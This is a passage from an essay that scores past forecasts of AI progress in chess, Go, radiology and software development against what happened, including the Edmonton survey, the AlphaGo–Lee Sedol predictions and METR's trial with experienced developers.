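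They had reasons to think so, because programmers had found in the 1970s that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. With a standard method for discarding unpromising lines, searching one ply deeper meant examining about six times as many positions. A machine 1,000 times as fast could therefore search nearly four plies deeper (6 to the power 3.86 is about 1,000) and gain about 770 points. Deep Thought's American rating was 2552, so its successor should have reached about 3320.

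Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, gives the speed of Deep Blue, the machine that beat him in 1997, as 200 million moves a second, a fifth of what its builders had planned. By the same rule, that speed would have added about 620 points to Deep Thought's rating, taking it to roughly 3170. Levy estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points above international ones in his playing days. Subtracting 150 points leaves about 3020, still above Kasparov's peak international rating of 2851. Deep Blue's win is consistent with that estimate, though a six-game match can't confirm the exact figure.

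The builders misjudged their schedule. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) note in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the team spent seven years preparing for the 1996 rematch.

### The Edmonton survey

The closest thing to a systematic poll took place at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada. *How Computers Play Chess* reports the year in which each of 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended expected a program to be able to beat the world champion. The respondents had a chance to watch the best machine of the day, Deep Thought, which won all five of its games at the event.

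Phelps and Whitley give the mean of the finite answers as 2005 and the median as apparently about 2000. They also name five respondents:

| Respondent | Answer in 1989 | Difference from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 3 years late |
| David Levy | 2014 | 17 years late |
| David Cahlander | never | no finite error |

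The mean covers only finite answers, because "never" cannot be averaged with a list of years. Leaving out the "nevers" makes the group look more optimistic than it was. A median can include them, because "never" goes at the end of the list. The median was three years too late and the mean eight. Since the mean was later than the median even without the "nevers", some people must have given very late dates, as Levy did.

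Five people are too few to compare players with programmers, and some of the five were both. Hsu was Deep Thought's principal designer, and Hyatt had written Cray Blitz. Kaufman was an International Master who also worked on chess programs. Levy was an International Master too, and had a business that developed chess programs. He had made his own extrapolation to 1994 but evidently didn't believe it, because his answer in Edmonton was 20 years later than the date on his graph.

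The question could also refer to either a single game or a match, and some of Phelps and Whitley's correspondents who noticed this in 1993 gave widely separated dates for the two. Don Wedding expected the champion to lose a game in 1996 and a match in 2020. Paul Rubin also chose 1996 for a game but "never" for a match, because he thought a champion who had already lost once would have no reason to accept a match. Both were right about the year of the first lost game. Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, said that in Edmonton they had been talking about a match that would decide whether a computer was champion.

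### Why Hyatt changed his mind

In March 1993, four years before Deep Blue won, Hyatt moved his forecast from 2000 to sometime between 2010 and 2020. The reasons he gave in the same discussion came from his own work on Cray Blitz.

The main one concerned the isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files to protect it and no enemy pawns able to stop its advance. Such a pawn wins some games because it may reach the far side of the board and become a queen, but it loses others because its owner ties up too many pieces defending it. Hyatt could usually tell which was likely, but his program could not. To calculate this, the program would have had to create the pawn, move all the pieces on both sides to their best squares and then work out the result, which took more moves than it could search. In a tournament two weeks earlier, it had gained such a pawn and evaluated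 its position highly, then become so tied up in defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw.

Hyatt thought that general rules of this kind would let programs surpass masters, and perhaps International Masters, but not players like Kasparov. He allowed that Deep Blue's tactics might be overwhelming if it could really search 14 plies, but he doubted it would reach that depth and believed Kasparov could survive the tactics anyway.

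Hyatt's observations about the pawn were sound, but he wrongly assumed that programmers had to solve the problem before a machine could become champion. In 1989 Winter had described two possible routes: computers would learn to judge long-term plans, or they would become so good at analysing variations that their inability to judge plans would hardly matter. Hyatt knew from years of work that the first route was blocked, but he underestimated the second, which depended partly on hardware that somebody else was building.

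Hyatt would have done better with a cruder method, extrapolating the machines' ratings from figures available to him. He put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best machines. Hsu and colleagues report that the Northwestern program passed 2000 in 1979 and that Deep Thought stood at 2552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. If that rate had continued and Kasparov's rating had stayed the same, the machines would have caught up in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999. Hyatt's forecast of 2010 at the earliest required progress to slow to less than 18 points a year. However, it is easy to choose this calculation in hindsight, and in another year the trend might have broken.

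### Who was wrong, and by how much

How far off each forecast was depends partly on whether 1997 is the right date. After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right and by how much they had missed, and compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and one from the annual gain in playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, which is a weaker claim than calling it the best.

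AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a later date, 2006, when the highest program rating on a Swedish list passed the highest human rating. By that standard, the Edmonton mean was only a year early, Hsu was 12 years early instead of three, and Levy's 2014 was eight years late. However, ratings from lists of programs aren't directly comparable with human ones, and the Edmonton question was about defeating the champion, so 1997 is the better date for judging the survey.

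The following table shows the other main forecasts, with errors measured from 1997.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Position | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | AI researchers and builders | 1967 | 30 years early |
| About 1982 | Newborn | builder | 1987 | 10 years early |
| About 1982 | Valvo | player | 1992 | 5 years early |
| About 1982 | The Spracklens | builders | 1997 | none |
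| About 1982 | Thompson | builder | after 2002 | more than 5 years late |
| 1986 | Levy | extrapolation | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Berliner | player and builder | 1992 or 1993 | 4 or 5 years early |
| 1989 | Kasparov | player | never | wrong after 8 years |
| 1993 | Hyatt | builder | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Rocks complained in 1989 that programmers had been wildly optimistic and that every chess writer who said "never" had been proved wrong. The first claim fits Simon and Newell and the second fits Smyslov, but other forecasters don't follow this pattern. Thompson and Hyatt knew as much about chess programs as almost anyone, and both predicted too late a date. Valvo and Kaufman, who were strong players, predicted dates that were too early, but by no more than five years. Like Levy, they had spent time around the machines. The players who ruled out a machine champion mostly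 argued from what they thought chess required, such as imagination.

Hyatt's error was larger than Simon and Newell's relative to the time remaining, and in the opposite direction. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for something that took 40, while Hyatt, in 1993, allowed 17 to 27 years for something that took four. He was also much closer to the event and had decades more evidence. The builders' knowledge didn't reliably prevent large errors, and correcting for their supposed optimism would have made Hyatt's forecast even worse.

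The mixed group in Edmonton did better than most individuals, with a median forecast of 2000, only three years late. The most common forecast in about 1982 was also 2000, made much further in advance. But 2000 is a round number, which Soviet television had also chosen for its discussion in 1963, and people may have settled on it because it sounded suitably distant. If IBM's machine had been ready in 1992 and had won, the same forecast would have been eight years late.

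## Go: forecasts from 1997 to 2016

After Deep Blue's victory, Go was the best-known board game at which people still beat machines easily. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Forecasters tried to predict when a program would beat the best players. After the public learned in January 2016 that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol that March, forecasters also tried to predict who would win. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

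A forecaster could be wrong about who would win the match but right about how soon machines would catch up with the top players. Schaeffer bet on Lee, but he also told Scientific American that with more work and computing power AlphaGo could do so "within a year or two".

### The "hundred years"

The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton whom it described as a fan of Go, as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." People often credit this line to AI experts, but Hut was neither an AI researcher nor a Go professional, so his forecast is poor evidence about either group.

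Hut's reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. This was true of the programs of the time, but the size of the gap between machines and people didn't show how fast it was closing. After Lee's defeat, the same reporter went back to Hut for The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016). Hut said he had been "way off, clearly".

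The Go programmers in the 1997 article described obstacles but gave no dates. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, and a chess player about 35. The newspaper estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead, even if it skipped most of the unpromising lines of play. It then couldn't easily tell who was winning, because a Go program can't add up the value of the pieces as a chess program does.

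### Three forecasters from other games

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had worked on Deep Thought and then Deep Blue, predicted in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that someone could build a champion-level Go machine within ten years. He planned to use brute force and was organising a student project at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to test it. He wrote that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, and that chess experts had made the same mistake 40 years earlier.

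Hsu thought better pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move, would make the search feasible. One standard method reduces the number of moves a program has to consider at each step to about the square root of the number available. Adding a second method reduces it to about the square root of that. With 200 moves available, a program searching 12 plies deep would then examine about 200^(12/4) = 200³, or eight million, positions. Deep Blue's team had not used the second method, and by Hsu's figures a 12-ply search in chess took about four billion positions.

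Evaluating the final positions would take the most computation. For each one, the program might have to examine between 1,000 and a million further positions to find out which stones would survive. Hsu expected faster hardware to make this possible. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, using hundreds of such chips together would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten years of progress would multiply it by 100 again, producing a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

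Hsu's date was right, with a year and a half to spare, but his forecast was less accurate about how the winning program would work. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue and relied on neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, to suggest moves and judge positions. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had not expected to play a significant role. He was right that computing power would matter. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which Brundage considered significantly more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program.

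David Levy's forecast was much less accurate. He had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994, and from then on he repeatedly said that programs would take until about 2035 to reach champion level. He explained in HuffPost that strong players often couldn't say why one position was better than another, except in vague terms such as "better shape", and he didn't see how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't extract this knowledge from the experts.

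This obstacle was as real as the passed pawn that had worried Hyatt in chess, and programmers again found a way around it. In January 2006 Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone won its first tournament using Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays many random games from the current position to the end and counts the wins. If it wins 73 percent of the games that begin with one move and 54 percent of those that begin with another, the first move is probably better, and the program doesn't need a definition of good shape to find it. The program then spends more time on the promising moves. Levy evidently kept to his date of 2035 for another ten years, although the new method had removed much of his reason for it.

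In 2014 Jonathan Schaeffer wrote *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* for IEEE Spectrum with Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto. The article explains the Monte Carlo method and reports that Schaeffer now thought a computer might plausibly beat the best players soon, though ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime. He was already an experienced builder of game programs in 2004, and his forecast that year failed largely because he made it just before the new method arrived.

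### Ten years or five

By 2014 Coulom had worked on Go for most of a decade. That March, his program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, meaning it had four stones on the board before Yoda's first move. When a reporter asked how long it would take a machine to win without a handicap, Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he didn't like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap 19 months later.

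Coulom probably knew as much about Go programs as anyone outside DeepMind, and he had some reason to be cautious. Crazy Stone had also needed four stones to beat a professional in 2013. Progress had stalled in the late 1990s and again around 2004, and another standstill might have lasted until someone had an idea as good as Monte Carlo search.

At a conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling gave Brundage an estimate of five years at most, which turned out to be right. That kind of forecast is easier to get right because it covers every date up to 2020. The Go specialist therefore gave a worse forecast than the poker specialist, although two people are far too few to show a pattern.

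### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, a panel was asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, answered first and began with a warning. He said that participants at a computer chess championship around 1980 had predicted when a machine would become world champion, and that everyone except him had been far too optimistic.

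The moderator then asked the audience for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and going down by tens. A reasonable number of people chose ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man spoke up, to laughter. AlphaGo beat Lee less than four years later.

Thompson's warning was misleading. His own prediction for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. But if he was recalling the discussion of about 1982, the most common answer there had missed by only about three years. By speaking first, he may have led people to choose later dates or to keep early ones to themselves. Starting at 90 years could have had the same effect.

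The wording makes the result even harder to interpret. "Ninety years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now", and people in the audience seem to have understood it differently. Those who raised their hands at ten years were right if they meant "within ten years", so more people may have agreed with the man who spoke up than it seemed. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they thought Go would take machines more than a century or because they preferred not to guess in public.

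Most of the audience did not build Go programs. The guests included pioneers of cryptography and the internet, who had no particular reason to follow computer Go. At most, the episode shows how eminent computer scientists responded to a confusing question after a discouraging introduction.

### Extending the trend

At the time of the centenary, anyone could have made a rough estimate from public ratings. Go players have grades called dan, and among amateurs one grade is worth about one handicap stone. In June 2012 the program Zen had a rating of 5 dan on KGS, an online server where people and programs played each other. The best players in the world were less than five stones stronger. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year, so they would draw level after

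5 stones ÷ 1 stone a year = 5 years,

or in about 2017. Another measurement gives a similar answer. In March 2012 Zen had beaten Masaki Takemiya, a leading Japanese professional, with a four-stone handicap, which points to 2016.

The gap was uncertain by a stone or two. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a discussion on a Go players' forum, records that one version of Zen had already won 62 percent of 58 rated games at 6 dan that March. But if programs improve by one stone a year, an error of that size moves the forecast date by only a year or two.

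The philosopher Nick Bostrom used almost the same rate, one dan a year, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he concluded that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. That implies a gap of about ten grades. He may have counted each of the nine professional grades as equal to an amateur one, although they are much closer together. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) notes that the top ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones. If this was Bostrom's mistake, any strong Go player could have corrected it and made the forecast about five years more accurate.

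The rate of improvement was harder to estimate. Müller (2015), in *Computer Go Research*, lists the handicaps with which programs had beaten people. These fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 13 in 1995, or one stone a year. But from 1995 to 2012, when Zen won with four stones, the fall averaged only about half a stone a year. The true rate was probably higher, because the programs of the 1990s had played promising youngsters and Zen had played a top professional. At half a stone a year, a gap of four or five stones would have taken until 2020 or 2022 to close. A careful forecaster in 2012 could therefore have given a range from about 2016 to 2022, with the right answer, 2016, at the early end.

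After 2012 the handicaps suggested an even later date. According to Müller's blog, *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (2015), Zen still took four stones against professionals at a conference in about September 2015, and won only one of its four games. Two other programs took five and six stones. Anyone updating the trend that month would have postponed the forecast, but AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October.

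In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. Brundage, who reports this forecast, counts it as one year off. He thinks that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, because progress had slowed, but not one ten or more years away. AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2017 instead of 2016, which would make Yamashita's error two years. By either date, his forecast was far more accurate than Levy's or Coulom's.

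Public programs began to improve quickly again just before AlphaGo became publicly known. Facebook's researchers combined a neural network with search, and their program gained two or three dan in a few months. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* said that humans might be about to lose their mastery in yet another area. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan on KGS.

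Even so, Zen was not close to Lee's level. After AlphaGo's victory, Uberdude's forum post *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* reported that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercially available program. Going from four stones to two had taken about four years, and at that rate Zen would have needed until about 2020 to play professionals on even terms. The simple calculation from 2012 may have come out nearly right because two errors cancelled: public programs improved more slowly than one stone a year, but DeepMind's program, built by a large team with far more computing power, improved much faster.

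### Who would win in Seoul

Players were confident before both of AlphaGo's matches. Fan Hui told the news agency AFP that when his match began he "never imagined" he could lose (*Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer*, 2016). Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association and the match referee, had also expected Fan to win. He told Scientific American that Go players expected computers to take another ten years or so to reach professional level.

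Fan's defeat did not change Lee Sedol's expectations much. About two weeks before his own match, he predicted a 5–0 win, according to Youkyung Lee's *Go master* (2016). On the eve of the first game, after watching a DeepMind presentation on how AlphaGo worked, he admitted that he could lose if he made mistakes. But he told reporters only that he might not win by such a large margin, so he seems to have still expected to win.

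Half a year later the European Go Federation asked some of Europe's top players about the match. Two recalled expecting Lee to win 5–0, and another had predicted 4–1. But one player had reasoned that Google would not have challenged Lee without a real chance of winning, and another had expected a tough fight. The players gave these predictions from memory after the match, but they had little reason to invent embarrassing ones.

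Hajin Lee, who had raised her opinion of AlphaGo after learning more about it, gave each side a 50 percent chance.

DeepMind's staff sounded hopeful but gave no odds in public, so their remarks cannot be scored. David Silver said the team would be "very disappointed" to lose, and added that people had tricks the team could not train the program against. Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo was going beyond what the best humans could do, then qualified this with "hopefully, eventually".

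Brundage tried to estimate AlphaGo's likely rating from DeepMind's published paper, which showed how the rating rose with the number of graphics processors at two seconds a move. In Seoul the program would have closer to five minutes, or 150 times as long. Brundage treated extra time like extra hardware and extended the trend to roughly 3500, about Lee's rating, so more thinking time alone might make the match even. DeepMind was also improving the program in other ways, which favoured AlphaGo. An outsider could therefore reach the right conclusion mostly from public data.

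### How near to perfect the players thought they were

Part of the players' confidence came from a belief about how well people already played Go. Before the match, one of the European players had thought that top professionals were "not that far from perfect play". Afterwards he said that he had clearly been wrong.

According to one contributor to the forum discussion *Man vs Machine article in wired* (2014), Go players had a popular saying that a top professional would need four stones to beat a god, meaning a perfect player. That is a large handicap, the same one Crazy Stone had needed against Yoda. Anyone who took the saying seriously should have expected that a machine could become much stronger than any human. But the estimate was a guess, because nobody had ever seen perfect play.

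The same belief made AlphaGo's strength hard to recognise during the games. Korean professionals commenting on the first game were quick to criticise AlphaGo's moves, and its victory shocked them. In the second game they were more careful and said that a move looked strange "from a human point of view". One European player teaching in Korea described a move that professionals would immediately have called a bad exchange, but that suddenly looked excellent later in the game.

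Some players then made the opposite mistake and overestimated AlphaGo. After two games, Kim Jiseok, one of the strongest players in Korea, bet other professionals that Lee would not win a single game, but Lee won the fourth.

### What the forecasting sites predicted

On 8 March, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance of winning the match, and Metaculus gave it 64 percent. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. AlphaGo won, so their Brier scores were (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12 and (0.64 − 1)² ≈ 0.13, better than the 0.25 baseline. Someone who gave AlphaGo a 10 percent chance would have scored 0.81. If Lee had won, the two sites would have scored about 0.42 and 0.41.

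Metaculus users had been much less confident about an earlier question, whether a program would beat a professional during 2016. Their forecast was near 20 percent before DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, and the announcement raised it to around 90. The first forecast was low in hindsight, but it covered only one year. If the chance had been 20 percent every year, the chance of a victory within three years would have been 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. That puts the median date for a victory at about the end of 2018, which was still too late, but by much less than Coulom's ten years.

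Accounts differ on what the superforecasters believed. Years later the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that they had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance against Lee, and that he had bet his own money on Lee too. Others replied by citing the figures of 65 and 64 percent, and one of them suggested that he might be remembering the earlier Metaculus question. Yudkowsky answered that both sites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters specifically.

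He was right about the sites, but he quoted only one superforecaster's comment, which can't establish what the others thought. On the Metaculus question about the match, a fairly large number of people chose 20 percent, but over 80 percent of the forecasters appear to have chosen a higher figure. Without a separate tally for superforecasters, the match can't count as evidence for or against them.

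### Who had seen the results

The players mostly backed Lee and the builders hoped to beat him, but the builders had information that nobody else had, so the match isn't a clean comparison of the two professions.

| Forecaster | Position | Knowledge of AlphaGo | Forecast for March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | player | public information and a presentation | Lee 5–0, later by a smaller margin |
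| Hajin Lee | Go official | had heard more about the program | 50 percent each |
| Fan Hui | player working with DeepMind | private | no prediction, but a "much stronger" machine |
| Schaeffer | AI researcher | public information | Lee |
| Silver | system builder | private | hoped to win, gave no odds |
| Good Judgment Open | open to the public | public information | AlphaGo, 65 percent |
| Metaculus | open to the public | public information | AlphaGo, 64 percent |

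Fan Hui's case best separates the effect of a forecaster's profession from the effect of access to the program. In October 2015 he was sure that he would beat it. He was still a Go professional in March 2016, but by then DeepMind had hired him to help improve the program. He had to keep his expectations secret, but he told AFP that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one that had beaten him. Schaeffer's forecast also suggests that access mattered, because he had spent decades building game programs and still backed Lee when he had only the published results to go on.

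DeepMind's advantage began well before the match. Google Research's January 2016 announcement, *AlphaGo*, describes ratings based on thousands of games against other programs, some of which started with four extra stones. The team invited Fan Hui to London after the program did well in such tests.

By March, the important fact known only to DeepMind was how much AlphaGo had improved since October. One of the European players complained that DeepMind had kept this secret. He cited a graph the company released later, in which the newer version won more than half its games against the older one even when the older one started with three or four handicap stones. He thought DeepMind had deliberately misled Lee by showing him a weak version. DeepMind may simply have improved the program after October, as Hassabis said it was trying to do.

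Another European player studied the games against Fan Hui and concluded that AlphaGo didn't look very strong. He may have been right about the October program. If Zen was less than five stones below the world's best in 2012, as its rating implied, then Fan Hui, a professional, was closer to them than that. A gain of three or four stones in five months could therefore have closed most or all of the gap between him and Lee. A program improving at the public rate of half a stone to one stone a year would have gained less than half a stone in that time.

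## Radiology and programming: forecasts about whole jobs

A match against the champion can show whether a machine has caught up with the best players of a game, but no single test can do this for an occupation, which involves many different tasks. Still, some forecasts about occupations have been specific enough to check. In 2016 an AI researcher predicted that software would soon outdo radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In 2025 software developers, economists and machine-learning experts predicted how much time AI tools would save on real programming tasks, and an experiment measured the effect.

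### Hinton's advice

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, told the conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he called it "completely obvious" that in five years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. His reason, according to The Decoder, was that the software would have broader experience. A program can learn from far more images than a doctor will ever see.

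The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and that nobody challenged him. None of the three was a radiologist. Gans found the argument compelling at the time because success with images had set off the recent boom in AI.

Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would do better than radiologists from his prescription, which makes sense only if hospitals would also need far fewer radiologists for a long time. The New Republic published a reply by a doctor who was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke. Eight years later, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, this doctor was still in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Someone who set out to become a radiologist in 2016 would therefore start work in the late 2020s and might practise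 for decades. A forecast for 2021 is a poor guide to how much work there will be by then. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, they would have needed about ten years to make up for the missing doctors.

### How well software reads images

In early 2026 about three quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), Wu describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. A company can get authorisation for a product that does one of these things well, so the number of products doesn't show that software reads images better than radiologists do.

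Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante with training in AI, said in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor at reading emergency images of the chest, bones and joints, but worse than a radiologist who specialises in such images. It also raises false alarms. On chest X-rays, for example, it often mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

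This is one doctor's judgement, and daily experience is a poor way to measure small differences in accuracy. Assodigitale cites estimates that people misread 3 to 5 percent of images. If radiologists erred on 4 percent of scans and software on 3 percent, the software would make ten fewer errors per thousand scans, a difference a busy doctor could easily miss. Still, if Palazón is roughly right, Hinton's prediction about reading images was wrong for 2021 and partly right for 2026, the later of his two dates.

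Even software that is better than radiologists on average may not make them redundant. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives a hypothetical example in which software finds 95 percent of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, a radiologist would find 90 percent of the nodules that the software missed, and together they would find

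95 + 0.9 × 5 = 99.5 percent.

If the radiologist missed exactly the same nodules as the software, the second reading would add nothing. The value of keeping the radiologist therefore depends on whether radiologists and software make different mistakes, as well as on which makes fewer.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hinton's advice also implied that the profession would shrink, and that prediction has been much less accurate. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish Society of Medical Radiology, told Xataka that the number of radiologists had risen and that demand for them had risen even more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average radiologist in the United States earned $571,000 in 2025. Assodigitale reports a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26 percent over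 the next three decades. That is less than 1 percent a year, and because it is a forecast, it can't prove Hinton wrong about the 2040s.

*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a Fortune commentary written with Patrick O'Donnell, also reports that radiologists were still in demand in November 2026, but its vacancy figures are for the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area had about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than is usual for a labour market of its size, and employers made about one hire for every four job postings. Both writers run programmes that prepare people for such careers, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

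Ángel Morales, a radiologist in San Sebastián who coordinates the Spanish society's committee on AI, told Xataka that Hinton had started from the incomplete premise that radiology was only pattern recognition. A radiologist also considers the patient's symptoms and history, decides which findings are urgent and takes responsibility for the decision. Morales added that European law treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires a radiologist to supervise it. Some radiologists also carry out procedures that image-reading software can't, such as using a scan to guide a needle to a tumour.

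Demand for scans has also grown. Morales attributes this to an ageing population, more complex cases and doctors ordering more tests. Del Cura thinks AI has contributed by making scans better and therefore more useful.

Two forecasters could agree completely about what software will do in radiology and still disagree about whether the profession will grow. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading images, software halves the time each reading takes, and the number of scans rises by 50 percent. If the other work per scan stays the same, each scan takes 75 percent as much of a radiologist's time as before, so hospitals need 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times as many radiologists, or 12.5 percent more. If reading images were the whole job, hospitals would need 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as many, or 25 percent fewer.

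In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is more reasonable, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because somebody would still have to learn the rest of the job. Nobody can check whether he was right about the direction unless he gives a new date. The Decoder reports that he now sees AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". This is close to Langlotz's view that AI will not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who use it will replace those who don't.

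### Did doctors know, or did they hope?

The Spanish radiologists explained Hinton's mistake almost a decade later, when they already knew the outcome, so surveys are better evidence of what doctors expected. *Acceptance of clinical artificial intelligence among physicians and medical students* reviewed 40 studies that touched on whether AI could replace physicians. Agreement that it could ranged from 6 to 78 percent, but was below half in 31 of the studies. In the reviewers' own questionnaire, 68 percent disagreed that AI would replace physicians.

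Most doctors have been right so far, but they also had a strong reason to hope they would be. A survey of radiologists and trainees in India offers a way to look for the effect of this self-interest. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 404 respondents rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within ten years. Of these, 113 (28 percent) chose 4 or 5, 184 (46 percent) chose 1 or 2, and 107 chose 3.

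Radiologists who did only diagnostic work were more concerned than those who did procedures, either alongside diagnosis or exclusively. If respondents had simply believed what suited them, the diagnostic radiologists should have been the most dismissive, because they had the most to lose. The answers therefore seem to reflect some knowledge of which parts of the job software could take over.

Other results are harder to attribute to respondents' knowledge. Radiologists over 50 were more concerned than younger ones, though they would lose fewer years of work to a change within ten years. More than half of the respondents had never used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so many had little experience of what the newest systems could do. The question also measured concern, not probability, so someone who thought replacement unlikely but disastrous could reasonably have chosen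 5.

*Physician Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* found that in South Korea, doctors in academic posts and experienced clinicians were less likely than students and trainees to think that AI would be better than doctors at diagnosis. Experience may have taught the senior doctors that diagnosis is harder than it looks, or they may have had more status to protect. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations if both lead to the same answer.

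Some outsiders also reached the doctors' conclusion. *Computerization and the future of primary care* cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that put the risk of automation for physicians and surgeons at under 1 percent. Frey and Osborne had no medical careers to defend, but their estimate was for physicians and surgeons in general, and radiologists spend far more of their time on images than most doctors do.

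### A trial with programmers

Programmers can try AI tools on their own work every day, which might help them predict what the tools will do for them. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested such predictions in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked for five years on the projects in the study, which typically contained over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the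 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

The coin toss matters because developers normally choose when to use AI. If they used it mainly on easy tasks, those tasks would take less time even if the tool didn't help at all. With random assignment, METR could attribute a difference in average times to the AI, apart from chance. The effect was

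S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time, and +0.5 that tasks took half as long again.

METR also asked 34 economists, mostly academics and doctoral students, and 54 machine-learning experts from universities and leading AI companies to predict the result. It gave both groups a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate answers. The table shows what each group expected for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

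| Forecast or result | Change in time | Time for a 100-minute task | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes | 43 points |
| Economists | −39% | 61 minutes | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes | 57 points |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes | 39 points |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes | – |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed the developers down. The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Even a 2 percent slowdown would be far from every forecast.

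Forecasters in the trial predicted an effect, not when AI would match a programmer, so an error of 57 percentage points can't be converted into years and compared with the errors about chess or Go.

### Why everyone expected a saving

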